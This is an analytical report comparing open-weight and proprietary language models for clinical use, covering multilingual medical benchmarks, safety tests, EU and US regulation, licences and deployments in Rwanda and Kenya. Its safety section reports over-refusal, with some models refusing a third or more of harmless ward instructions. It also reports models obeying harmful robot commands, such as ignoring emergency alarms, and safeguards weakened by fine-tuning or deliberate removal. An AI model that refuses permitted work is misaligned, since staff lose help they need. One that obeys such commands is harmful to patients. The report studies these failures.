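The gap between open-weight and proprietary models is no wider in Thai than in English. Nearly all of the extra gap comes from Swahili and Zulu, where the choice of open model matters a good deal. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B both averaged about 65% across all nine languages, but Qwen lost 26.8 points in the lower-resource languages and Gemma lost 9.7.

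Some of the Zulu scores are too low to be a good measure of medical knowledge. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B got one of 75 questions right on one exam, where guessing would have got about 15. It probably often failed to return a valid letter, since the set-up allowed only 32 tokens per answer. A model that cannot follow a simple instruction in Zulu is still of no use to a nurse who writes in Zulu, even if it has the medical knowledge.

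### Written answers

The 400 open questions show the same pattern more clearly, because here an open-weight model led in English. The team ran ten models and had GPT-5.5 mark each answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with a reference answer, clinical consensus, appropriateness and safety. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Model | Access | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
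| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 4.10 | 4.51 | 4.30 | 4.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | proprietary | 3.74 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open-weight | 4.31 | 3.79 | 3.52 | 3.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open-weight | 3.90 | 3.73 | 3.33 | 3.06 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | open-weight | 4.15 | 3.82 | 2.40 | 2.06 |

A hospital that tested these models only in English would have picked DeepSeek-V3, which trails GPT-5.4 by 0.9 points in Zulu.

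Language itself was the main problem. Across all ten models, half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu answers had faulty medical terminology, and 31% of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages. Low safety scores were less common, at 17% in Swahili and 23% in Zulu. These figures include the two proprietary models, which did much better, so the rates for the open-weight models must be higher.

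The LLM judge is a weak point. *HealMed* compared its marks with those of medical experts on 45 answers each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Agreement was good in Thai (a concordance of 0.77, where 1 is perfect) but very poor in Japanese (0.11), where the judge marked 0.76 points lower than the experts. Nobody checked the judge in Swahili or Zulu. However, a judge that was harsher on Zulu answers in general would have marked GPT-5.4 down too, but GPT-5.4 scored higher in Zulu than in English. The ranking of models within Zulu is therefore more believable than the exact size of the gap.

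### The age and size of the open models

The selection of models favours the proprietary side. All nine open-weight models date from September 2024 to May 2025, while three of the five proprietary models came out in 2026 and a fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, in December 2025. Eight of the open-weight models have fewer than 73 billion parameters. The proprietary models are probably larger, though their owners do not publish the sizes. The ninth open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters but does not reason before it answers.

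Model age does not explain much of the gap. o4-mini, a proprietary model from April 2025, averaged 81.6% in the three lower-resource languages, as good as GPT-5.4, which came out eleven months later. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model released around the same time as o4-mini, averaged 58.6%. Model size remains a possible explanation, but the *HealMed* panel has no large open-weight reasoning model to test it.

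### GlobMed-Bench

Yang and colleagues' GlobMed-Bench does include such models. It covers 12 proprietary and 44 open-weight models in 12 languages, four of them African: Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Its 9,670 questions come from the same six sources as *HealMed*'s fixed-answer items, and each model answered each question five times in every language.

The gap between the best proprietary and open-weight models is small. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 77.25% and o4-mini 77.22%, against 74.74% for gpt-oss-120b and 74.56% for DeepSeek-R1. This is partly because the proprietary models are older than most of those in *HealMed*. The team also ran the GPT-5 series at its "minimal" reasoning setting, which probably lowered GPT-5's score (75.98%) and may have kept it from ranking first.

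*HealMed* and GlobMed-Bench both tested o4-mini, which scored about the same as the proprietary models of 2026 on *HealMed*. On GlobMed-Bench, gpt-oss-120b and R1 scored less than three points below o4-mini, so including them in *HealMed* would probably have closed much of its gap between open-weight and proprietary models.

The average also covers eight languages in which the best models of both kinds do about equally well. The African languages show a wider gap. These are scores from the first of the five runs on HeadQA, a set of exam questions from the Spanish health system:

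| Model | Access | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | proprietary | 88.6 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | proprietary | 90.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 71.4 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 89.7 | 84.2 | 77.2 | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 88.0 | 78.0 | 75.4 | 68.4 | 53.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | open-weight | 78.4 | 69.2 | 68.9 | 62.8 | 32.9 |
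| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | open-weight | 84.0 | 36.0 | 11.3 | 18.1 | 14.6 |

R1 scored a point higher than Gemini in English but an average of 8 points lower in the four African languages. gpt-oss-120b was less than a point behind Gemini in English but 14 points behind in the African languages. The pattern was similar on MedNLI, where models judge whether a statement follows from a patient's notes. In one run, GPT-5 led gpt-oss-120b by 7 points in the African languages, while both averaged 84.5% in the other eight.

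Open models do much better in these results than in *HealMed*'s, and R1 does well in Swahili. The results are less encouraging for a clinic that wants to run its own model. R1 is too expensive for most clinics to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a desktop machine, but in Swahili it gets 22% of these questions wrong, nearly twice Gemini's 12%. Qwen3-8B would fit on a laptop, but it scored 84% in English and 11% in Zulu, well below guessing, which makes it a poor choice for a clinic in KwaZulu-Natal despite its English score.

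There is also a little evidence on open-ended questions. Yang and colleagues translated 30 HealthBench conversations into five languages and had two medical experts in each language mark the answers without knowing which model had written them. In Swahili, R1 scored 66.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 68.1. In Yoruba, R1 scored 60.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.0. With 30 conversations, the margin of error is well above 10 points, so neither difference is good evidence that one model is better.

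### What translation does to the scores

Most multilingual medical tests are machine translations of English ones, and translation errors can lower a model's score. The *HealMed* team measured the effect by running the models on both the machine translations and the corrected versions. On the fixed-answer questions, scores moved up or down by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, more than in any higher-resource language. The team concludes that low scores on tests built only on machine translation may reflect bad translations rather than weak models.

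Chance could explain a good part of these changes. Each model answered each question once, with some randomness in its choice of words, and most of the question sets have only 75 items. If 15% of a model's answers switched between right and wrong from one run to the next, its score on 75 questions would typically move by three or four points even if the text stayed exactly the same. Models that are half guessing in Zulu probably switch more often than that. The experts changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu and 1.8% in Swahili, compared with 9.1% in Thai, which also makes it hard to credit translation with the whole effect. (None of the 23 experts lists an affiliation in Africa, so the low figures could also mean that reviewers let more pass in those two languages.)

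On written answers, the corrected questions produced lower scores in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set. The differences were small, averaging between 0.06 and 0.12 points. The team suggests that the LLM judge may favour the literal wording of machine translations.

Even at face value, changes of four to six points are far smaller than the gaps of 19 and 31 points in Swahili and Zulu. The test set-up may matter more. *HealMed* took its Swahili and Zulu translations from GlobMed, so some models answered nearly the same text in both tests. On the HeadQA questions in Zulu, o4-mini scored 82.5% in GlobMed-Bench and 85.3% in *HealMed*. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 64.7% to 54.7%, MedGemma-27B from 65.9% to 40.0% and Qwen2.5-72B from 44.0% to 9.3%. *HealMed* used only 75 of these questions, but the resulting margin of error, about 11 points either way, cannot account for the two largest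 falls. The 32-token limit is a plausible cause, because models that give long answers in Zulu would reach it before giving a letter. *HealMed* therefore probably overstates how far open-weight models trail in the two African languages.

Correcting a translation also does not make the question local, since even a perfect Zulu version of a Spanish exam question concerns the diseases, drugs and hospitals of Spain. Standards for a good translation vary too. A Thai clinician told the *HealMed* team that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai equivalent, and that writing them in Thai script can make them harder to recognise. None of these tests covers Kinyarwanda, although the Horizon 1000 programme begins in Rwanda.

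### Reliability in fifteen languages

Accuracy on exam questions does not measure whether a model admits that it does not know, or gives in when a user insists on something false. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 28,800 items in 15 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Nepali, Hausa, Somali and Swahili. GPT-4o wrote the questions from leaflets that the US National Library of Medicine publishes with professional translations.

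To test consistency, they added a risk factor to a case, such as a family history of a disease, and then stated that it did not apply. A consistent model should answer as it did before. The score is the similarity between its two answers, where 1 means identical:

| Model | Access | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | proprietary | 0.781 | 0.743 |
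| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 0.765 | 0.735 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 0.749 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-32B | open-weight | 0.745 | 0.680 |

The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 grew from 0.016 to 0.055. On resisting users' false beliefs, R1 scored highest of all the models in the high-resource languages but slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro in the low-resource ones. The differences on that scale are tiny, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern in the other tests.

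Ghosh and colleagues also told the models to say when they were unsure, and measured how often they did so instead of giving a wrong answer. R1 did so 91% of the time in the middle group of languages (Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali) and 84% in the low-resource group. Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model, fell from 91% to 25%. This is dangerous in a clinic because staff who had learned to rely on the model to admit uncertainty in one language would get confident errors in another. The open-weight medical models admitted uncertainty only 40% to 42% of the time even in the middle group.

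The models in *CLINIC* are now old, and GPT-4o mini was both one of the models tested and the grader. The results are more useful for showing how performance drops between languages than for ranking today's models.

### Training small models in more languages

Advocates of open models can reasonably reply to these results that anyone can train an open-weight model further in the languages it lacks. Yang and colleagues tried this with four small models, using medical questions and answers in the 12 languages of their benchmark. For the two 4-billion-parameter models, they added worked reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b, kept mainly the examples where it consistently reached the right answer, and translated these too.

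| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 39.1% | 54.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 4 billion | 42.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 43.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 47.9% | 66.2% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 15 to 18 percentage points, a relative gain of nearly 40%, and more than tripled in some low-resource languages. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model beat MedGemma-27B (64.8%) and came within about a point of gpt-oss-20b. It was still 11 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a third of the questions wrong.

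Much of the gain comes from learning the test formats. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 3.8% in Wolof on BioNLI, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so the low score mostly reflects invalid answers. After training it scored 70.3%. MedGemma-4B gained 42 points on BioNLI and 30 on MedNLI. Its average over all six tests rose by 15.3 points, which implies an average gain of only about 5 points on the four sets of exam questions, and its HeadQA score fell slightly. The training and test questions also came from the same collections, so the models had practised the same formats.

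This is still a larger gain than most medical training has achieved. On the same benchmark, the HuatuoGPT-o1 models, which were trained for medicine but not for African languages, gained less than 4 points over their base models, and the OpenBioLLM models scored lower than theirs. For languages such as Zulu, training in the language seems to help more than medical training without it.

A clinic cannot download these models, however. MedNLI is built from real hospital notes, and its terms of use prevent Yang and colleagues from releasing weights trained on it. They have published their code and the rest of the data, so a university or health ministry could repeat the training without MedNLI. Renting the 16 H100 GPUs they used would cost $32 an hour at the $2 per GPU that Warner and colleagues assumed. It would be harder to find clinicians who speak Wolof or Yoruba to check what the model had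 learned.

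## Safety, licences and responsibility when a clinic runs the model itself

The fifth premise of the access argument is that a clinic can use an open model safely without a vendor. A vendor can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, take legal responsibility for a certified product and keep the service running. A clinic that downloads weights gets only the safeguards the developer trained into them, and must itself handle legal responsibility and keep the service running.

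### A simulated robot in a patient's room

A test from April 2026 found a large safety gap between open-weight and proprietary models. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot that moves around a patient's room and handles objects. They gave the models 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, including delayed emergency response, physical abuse, theft of supplies, breaches of privacy and tampering with medical devices. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the instructions but refused to write three of the categories, so the smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrote those.

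In each trial the model received a list of 11 robot skills and a description of a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Then it received one instruction, for example to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. The model could refuse or reply with a command for the robot, and a mock server simulated carrying it out. GPT-5.4 checked the exchange against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. An exchange counted as a violation if it broke at least one principle.

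The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. The averages for the main model families show the same divide:

| Family | Access | Average violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | proprietary | 13.5% |
| Gemini | proprietary | 28.0% |
| GPT | proprietary | 36.9% |
| Qwen | open-weight | 63.4% |
| Gemma | open-weight | 64.4% |
| Llama | open-weight | 80.7% |

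Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every instruction into a harmless one, to test whether the safer models refused everything. Most of them did not, and the average refusal rate on harmless instructions was 11.9%. But Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%, which would make either model frustrating to use on a ward.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the ranking. One of the "harmful" instructions tells the robot to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately, which a nurse might properly say in an emergency. Device tampering was one of the categories with the highest violation rates, and in some of those cases it may have been reasonable to comply. GPT models also wrote, checked and marked nearly everything, and the two researchers checked only 45 of the marks by hand. The marking does not seem to have been biased towards GPT models,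 though, since Claude and Gemini did better.

### How much size and age explain

Nakao and Takemoto attribute the differences among open-weight models mainly to size and release date. Their regression on 45 open-weight models gives

predicted violation rate (%) = 69.2 − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × release date

where size (on a logarithmic scale) and release date are both measured in standard deviations from the group's average. An open-weight model one standard deviation larger and one standard deviation newer than average would therefore break the rules about 46% of the time. To reach the proprietary median of 23.7%, it would have to be nearly two standard deviations above average on both. The predictions are rough, with a typical error of about 15 points.

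This regression cannot show how much each factor contributes to the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, because it excludes proprietary models, whose sizes are unpublished. Newer models were safer in both groups, but proprietary models had lower violation rates throughout the period, so release date explains only part of the gap. The open-weight group was also skewed towards older models, since 17 of the 46 were Llama models or medical versions of them, built on 2024 releases. The 49-point difference between the medians therefore probably overstates the gap between good current models of each kind.

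The effect of size puts clinics at a disadvantage, because small models are the ones they can afford to run. A model of average age that is one standard deviation smaller than average has a predicted rate of about 80%. The test did not include gpt-oss-120b, the strongest model discussed earlier that fits on a desktop machine.

Medical training did not reliably make models safer. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose base models, and seven had lower violation rates. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was safer than Gemma at 27 billion parameters but less safe at 4 billion.

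A clinic could also try including a reminder to behave responsibly in every instruction. In the 17 least safe models, such a reminder lowered the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made the small MedGemma model refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

### Harmful requests and ordinary mistakes

These results do not carry over directly to clinical questions, because a nurse who asks about a dose is not trying to hurt anyone and the model answers her in sentences, not robot commands. Nakao and Takemoto cite research in which models refused harmful requests much less often when they had to reply in a fixed format than they did in conversation.

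A second test suggests that the format matters a great deal. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), models answered in ordinary text 1,100 high-risk medical queries on subjects such as toxicology and covert poisoning. The table gives the share of answers that were unsafe and the share that also contained harmful guidance a person could act on.

| Open-weight model | Unsafe | Unsafe and actionable |
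| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after medical fine-tuning | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Med-V1 3B | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.9% | 31.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8% | 53.5% |

Every Llama model in the robot test had a violation rate above 60%, yet Llama 3.1 8B gave an unsafe answer to fewer than 2% of these queries. Stronger proprietary models also failed less often here, but still failed sometimes. The choice among open-weight models matters a great deal, though, and a clinic that picked a medical model because of its name could do far worse than one that picked a general model of the same size.

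Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Medical fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe answers from about 18 to about 53 out of 1,100, an increase too large to be chance. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier work in which fine-tuning weakened safeguards even when the training data was harmless. A clinic that trains a model on local cases, as advocates of open models recommend, should therefore repeat its safety tests after training. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards on purpose. For one recent Chinese model, this would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

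Both tests measure whether a model refuses. Wrong answers are probably a greater danger in a clinic, and the measured gap is smaller for them. On LiveMedBench, gpt-oss-120b trailed GPT-5.2 by 8 percentage points on the accuracy criteria, and a clinic would have to check either model's answers.

The owner of a proprietary model may not supervise the products others build on it. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examines medical chatbots that outside developers offer through OpenAI's store. More than 49% of those checked against OpenAI's usage policies broke them, and many advertised unsafe consultations or scams in their descriptions. A chatbot's popularity, measured by its number of conversations, was almost unrelated to how often it invented clinical facts.

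### Who answers for an error

A clinician who acts on a wrong answer generally remains responsible for the treatment, whichever model produced it. The more difficult question is whether anyone else shares that responsibility, and it depends mostly on what the clinic obtained:

| What the clinic uses | Who stands behind the tool |
| --- | --- |
| A certified medical product | the manufacturer, for the purpose it declared |
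| A general proprietary model | usually nobody, because the contract disclaims clinical responsibility |
| An open-weight model | nobody, because the licence offers the model without warranty |

A clinic that switches from a general proprietary chatbot to an open-weight model gives up less legal protection than it might expect. OpenAI's contract terms for health data, for example, already leave diagnosis and treatment to the customer. A clinic loses more by giving up a certified product.

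Under EU Directive 2024/2853, software counts as a product, so a patient injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026, and it exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether that exemption protects a company that gives away its model weights but earns money from related services.

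### Building or buying under EU law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR, Regulation 2017/745) applies to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. A general language model is not a medical device merely because a doctor can ask it medical questions. A hospital that turns the model into a tool for suggesting diagnoses gives it a medical purpose and takes on the manufacturer's role, whether the model is open-weight or proprietary.

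A hospital that buys a diagnostic product gets one with a CE mark. For software that informs diagnosis or treatment, the mark normally requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. A hospital that builds its own tool can instead use the in-house route in Article 5(5). Steinbach, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The AMPEL Platform*, describe this route from experience at Leipzig's university hospital, which put its own decision-support software into service in early 2026. They list three main conditions:

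1. The hospital makes and uses the device only within the same legal entity.
2. No comparable device is on the market that meets the need.
3. The hospital has a suitable quality management system, with documented procedures for development, testing and correction.

The in-house route needs no notified body. EU guidance supports the Leipzig team on this point, as a table in the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), which the law firm Hogan Lovells reproduces, lists in-house devices as needing none. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), about an eye-screening tool in Spain, instead states that a notified body has to approve in-house tools as well.

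These conditions make it harder for in-house models to widen access. The first would prevent twelve independent clinics from sharing one in-house diagnostic tool, although sharing is the best way to make a local machine affordable. The second concerns what a device does and how well, so a hospital can't use the in-house route just because the certified product is too expensive. Publishing the software is also risky, because regulators could treat publication as placing it on the market, and the hospital would then have to stop using it. The Leipzig team obtained a legal opinion and published its code without the module that reads patient data, so that the published part is not a medical device. Every hospital that adopts the code has to write that module itself.

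This is a lot of work even for a large hospital. Leipzig's team spent four years turning a research project into a platform that other hospitals can use, and the hospital set up a new department and paid for outside advice on its quality system. The team does not describe the software as a language model, which would probably be harder to test because it can give many different answers to the same question. But this route gives the hospital more freedom to study and change the tool. A certificate does not show that a product improves care. Steinbach and colleagues cite research that fewer than 1% of marketed decision-support devices have evidence on patient outcomes.

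In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that Steinbach and colleagues expect to reduce the burden on in-house devices. The European Parliament plans to vote on the simplification in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

### The AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it. A certified diagnostic product therefore usually counts as high-risk, while an in-house tool under Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation does not.

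| | Hospital builds its own tool on an open model | Hospital buys a certified product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer under the MDR | the hospital | the company |
| Notified body | no | normally yes |
| High-risk under the AI Act | no | normally yes |
| Hospital's main duties | design, testing, documentation, correction of faults | use as instructed, human oversight, monitoring |
| Sharing with other organisations | not as an in-house device | the company may sell it to anyone |

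If a hospital substantially modifies a high-risk product or uses it for a different medical purpose, it can unintentionally take on the legal duties of the company that made the product.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. Products on the market by then remain exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Hospitals already have to support their staff in learning about AI, but the amended rule does not require any particular level of knowledge.

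Medical devices may not stay in the AI Act's high-risk regime, although the law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that they will. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the Commission's December 2025 package would move them to another part of the Act, where few of its requirements apply directly. The July 2026 regulation made that move only for machinery. The package is still going through Parliament, so medical devices could still be moved if lawmakers keep that part.

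### The United States

American law also classifies software by its function, not by whether its weights are open. Since 2016, decision-support software has not counted as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information of the kind clinicians normally use, must give recommendations to health professionals, and must let them independently review the basis of each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. The guidance is final but, like all FDA guidance, not legally binding.

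A hospital that runs an open model to help doctors search guidelines, with each answer linked to its source passage, has a good case that the tool is not a device. A hospital whose model gives patients a diagnosis does not, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. The fourth condition is difficult for language models to meet because a model's fluent explanation may not be the real basis of its answer. Retrieving answers from documents that the clinician can open makes this easier. All this applies equally to proprietary models.

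The United States has nothing quite like the EU's in-house route for hospitals. FDA policy does not treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers when they write or alter software solely for their own practice, which would help a small clinic more than a hospital chain. A hospital that buys an FDA-cleared device can rely on the manufacturer's testing for the cleared use, but not if it retrains the model or uses it for something else.

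Most of the clinics that the access argument concerns are outside the EU and the US and answer to their own national regulators. A tool that is legal in Germany or the US is not automatically legal in Rwanda.

### What the licences allow

Even where the law allows a tool, the model's licence may not. The main types are:

| Licence | Examples | Limits that matter to a clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1, MediPhi | keep the copyright notice; no warranty |
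| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss, Qwen3 | keep the notices and mark changes; no warranty |
| Llama community licence | Llama 3.1 | no unlicensed practice of medicine; separate permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users |
| Google's terms for health models | MedGemma | the user must validate the model and obtain any regulatory approval |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are the simplest for a clinic because neither restricts medical use. Llama's licence bans the unlicensed practice of medicine, which would not affect a doctor but could be a problem for a charity offering automated diagnosis where there are no doctors. Serving such places is one of the strongest arguments for open models. Google states in its documentation for the first MedGemma models that their output is not meant to guide diagnosis or treatment directly, so a clinic that uses them as downloaded for those purposes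 is going against the developer's advice.

Licences can also become stricter from one model to the next. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A clinic is unlikely to be large enough to be affected, but a hosting company that serves many clinics might be, and it could pass on the cost.

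Developers can also stop publishing their best models. Alibaba released many of its Qwen models openly but withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025. Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of open weights, withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026. Open-weight models have kept improving because other companies, most of them Chinese, continued to release theirs.

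### The objection to Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report warning American companies about Chinese open-weight models. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models would take several years and cost billions. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

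The chairs' seven-month investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, not hospitals. Some of the chairs' concerns apply to a clinic more than others.

A clinic that runs the weights itself has little risk of sending patient data to China. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the committees' view that companies substantially reduce this risk by running the models on American servers.

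Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. The chairs argue that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and a clinic cannot inspect training data that the developer never published. The training data for gpt-oss, MedGemma and every proprietary model is also unpublished. The evidence the chairs describe in most detail is an American developer's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level close to an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous to release. That is a reason to worry about who else can use the model, but it gives a clinic little reason to distrust the model's medical advice.

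The third concern is dependence. DoorDash told the investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A clinic that uses a model only to answer questions could switch much faster, though it would have to repeat its tests. The chairs also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would leave clinics abroad with the versions they already had.

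In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and a clinic can choose a model without settling the argument.

Some clinics could avoid Chinese models and lose very little performance. gpt-oss-120b is American, fits on a desktop machine and scored within a point of Baichuan M3 on LiveMedBench. The loss would be greater for clinics that need the strongest open model, because Kimi K3 is Chinese, and for those working in African languages, where DeepSeek-R1 did better than gpt-oss-120b on the exam questions. American hospitals with federal contracts still have the most reason to avoid Chinese models, because they could be forced to switch if Congress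 adopts the recommendations.

### What a downloaded copy secures

A clinic that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or leaves the country. Apache 2.0 grants perpetual and irrevocable permission, and a different licence on a later model does not change the terms for the earlier one. Llama's licence is less secure because Meta can end it if the user breaches the terms, and the user must then delete the model.

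Because the weights stay fixed, a hospital that spends months testing a tool can be confident it is still running the model it tested. With a proprietary model, a vendor's update can make those tests, and any published trial of the old version, out of date. Proprietary developers partly solve this by offering programmers dated versions, which prevent silent changes. Nakao and Takemoto, for instance, used a version of GPT-5.4 fixed on 5 March 2026. But the developer can still retire a dated version, as Google did with the Gemini 2.5 Pro version in the original HealthBench results.

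A hosted open model gives a clinic only part of this security. The hosting company can drop the model, or store it at lower precision without the clinic noticing. The clinic can move to another host or buy its own machine if it kept a copy of the weights or can still download them.

A clinic that keeps the same weights also keeps their faults. The weights will not be updated when a drug is introduced or withdrawn, so the clinic has to supply current guidelines through retrieval. If researchers find that the model gives dangerous advice on some subject, a vendor can correct its service for every customer at once. A clinic that runs its own copy needs a member of staff whose job includes keeping track of such problems, finding or making a corrected version, and testing it again.

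## What is known from use in clinics

The access argument also assumes that having a model improves care. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Kenya, in which clinicians received a tool built on OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o. Their notes and treatment plans improved, but the trial did not show that more of their patients recovered. Chinese hospitals and a Kenyan charity use open-weight models on a large scale, but researchers have measured the effects much less.

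### Questions from community health workers in Rwanda

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who have narrow training and often no doctor nearby to ask. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 of them to describe typical patients and say what they would want to ask a clinician. The workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda. Nurses rejected 1,534, for example because details were missing or the recording was inaudible, which left 5,609. Malaria was the most common named subject, followed by the health of mothers and newborns.

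Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses wrote answers, and so did five models. Expert evaluators then rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures, each scored out of 5, such as understanding of the local context and omission of important information. These are the models' averages on the questions in English:

| Model | Access | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2 Flash | proprietary | 4.56 |
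| GPT-4o | proprietary | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | proprietary | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | open-weight, medical | 3.99 |

All five models scored higher than the local clinicians. Gemini, the best proprietary model, scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on average, and R1 scored about halfway between the two. R1 was the least consistent of the five models.

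The evaluators seem to have preferred long, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for keeping out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. Long, structured answers also tend to score higher on rubric-graded tests. A health worker in a patient's home may prefer a short answer, and the study did not test whether workers would understand or follow the advice. The task was also easier for the models than it would be in practice, because linguists had corrected the transcripts of the recordings.

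Meditron's output was unusable on the 105 questions that the models answered in Kinyarwanda. The other four models lost 0.15 points on average and still beat the clinicians. That loss is small compared with the drops in Zulu and Swahili described earlier, but this study did not include the small models that did worst in those languages.

The models' answers were more than 500 times cheaper than the clinicians'. A model's answer cost 0.35 US cents in English and 0.44 cents in Kinyarwanda, which needs about 30% more tokens for the same content. A nurse's answer cost $3.80 and a general practitioner's $5.43, though Rutunda and colleagues think these figures are probably too high because they paid consultants' rates. The comparison also leaves out the cost of checking the models' answers. The study paid evaluators $9.17 per assessment. A tenth of that fee would still be about 260 times the cost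 of producing an answer in English, and Rutunda and colleagues calculate that at this rate, checking one answer per health worker per working day would cost Rwanda over $13 million a year.

### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship, see most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by Penda and OpenAI, describes AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' work. When an officer finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow is a warning that the officer can choose to open.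 Red is a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes the decision.

Penda needed several attempts to make this work. In the first version, officers had to press a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda chose GPT-4o because advice from reasoning models would have arrived too late to be useful. A clinic running an open-weight reasoning model on a slow desktop computer would have the same problem.

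Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. This would mean that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts, since the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

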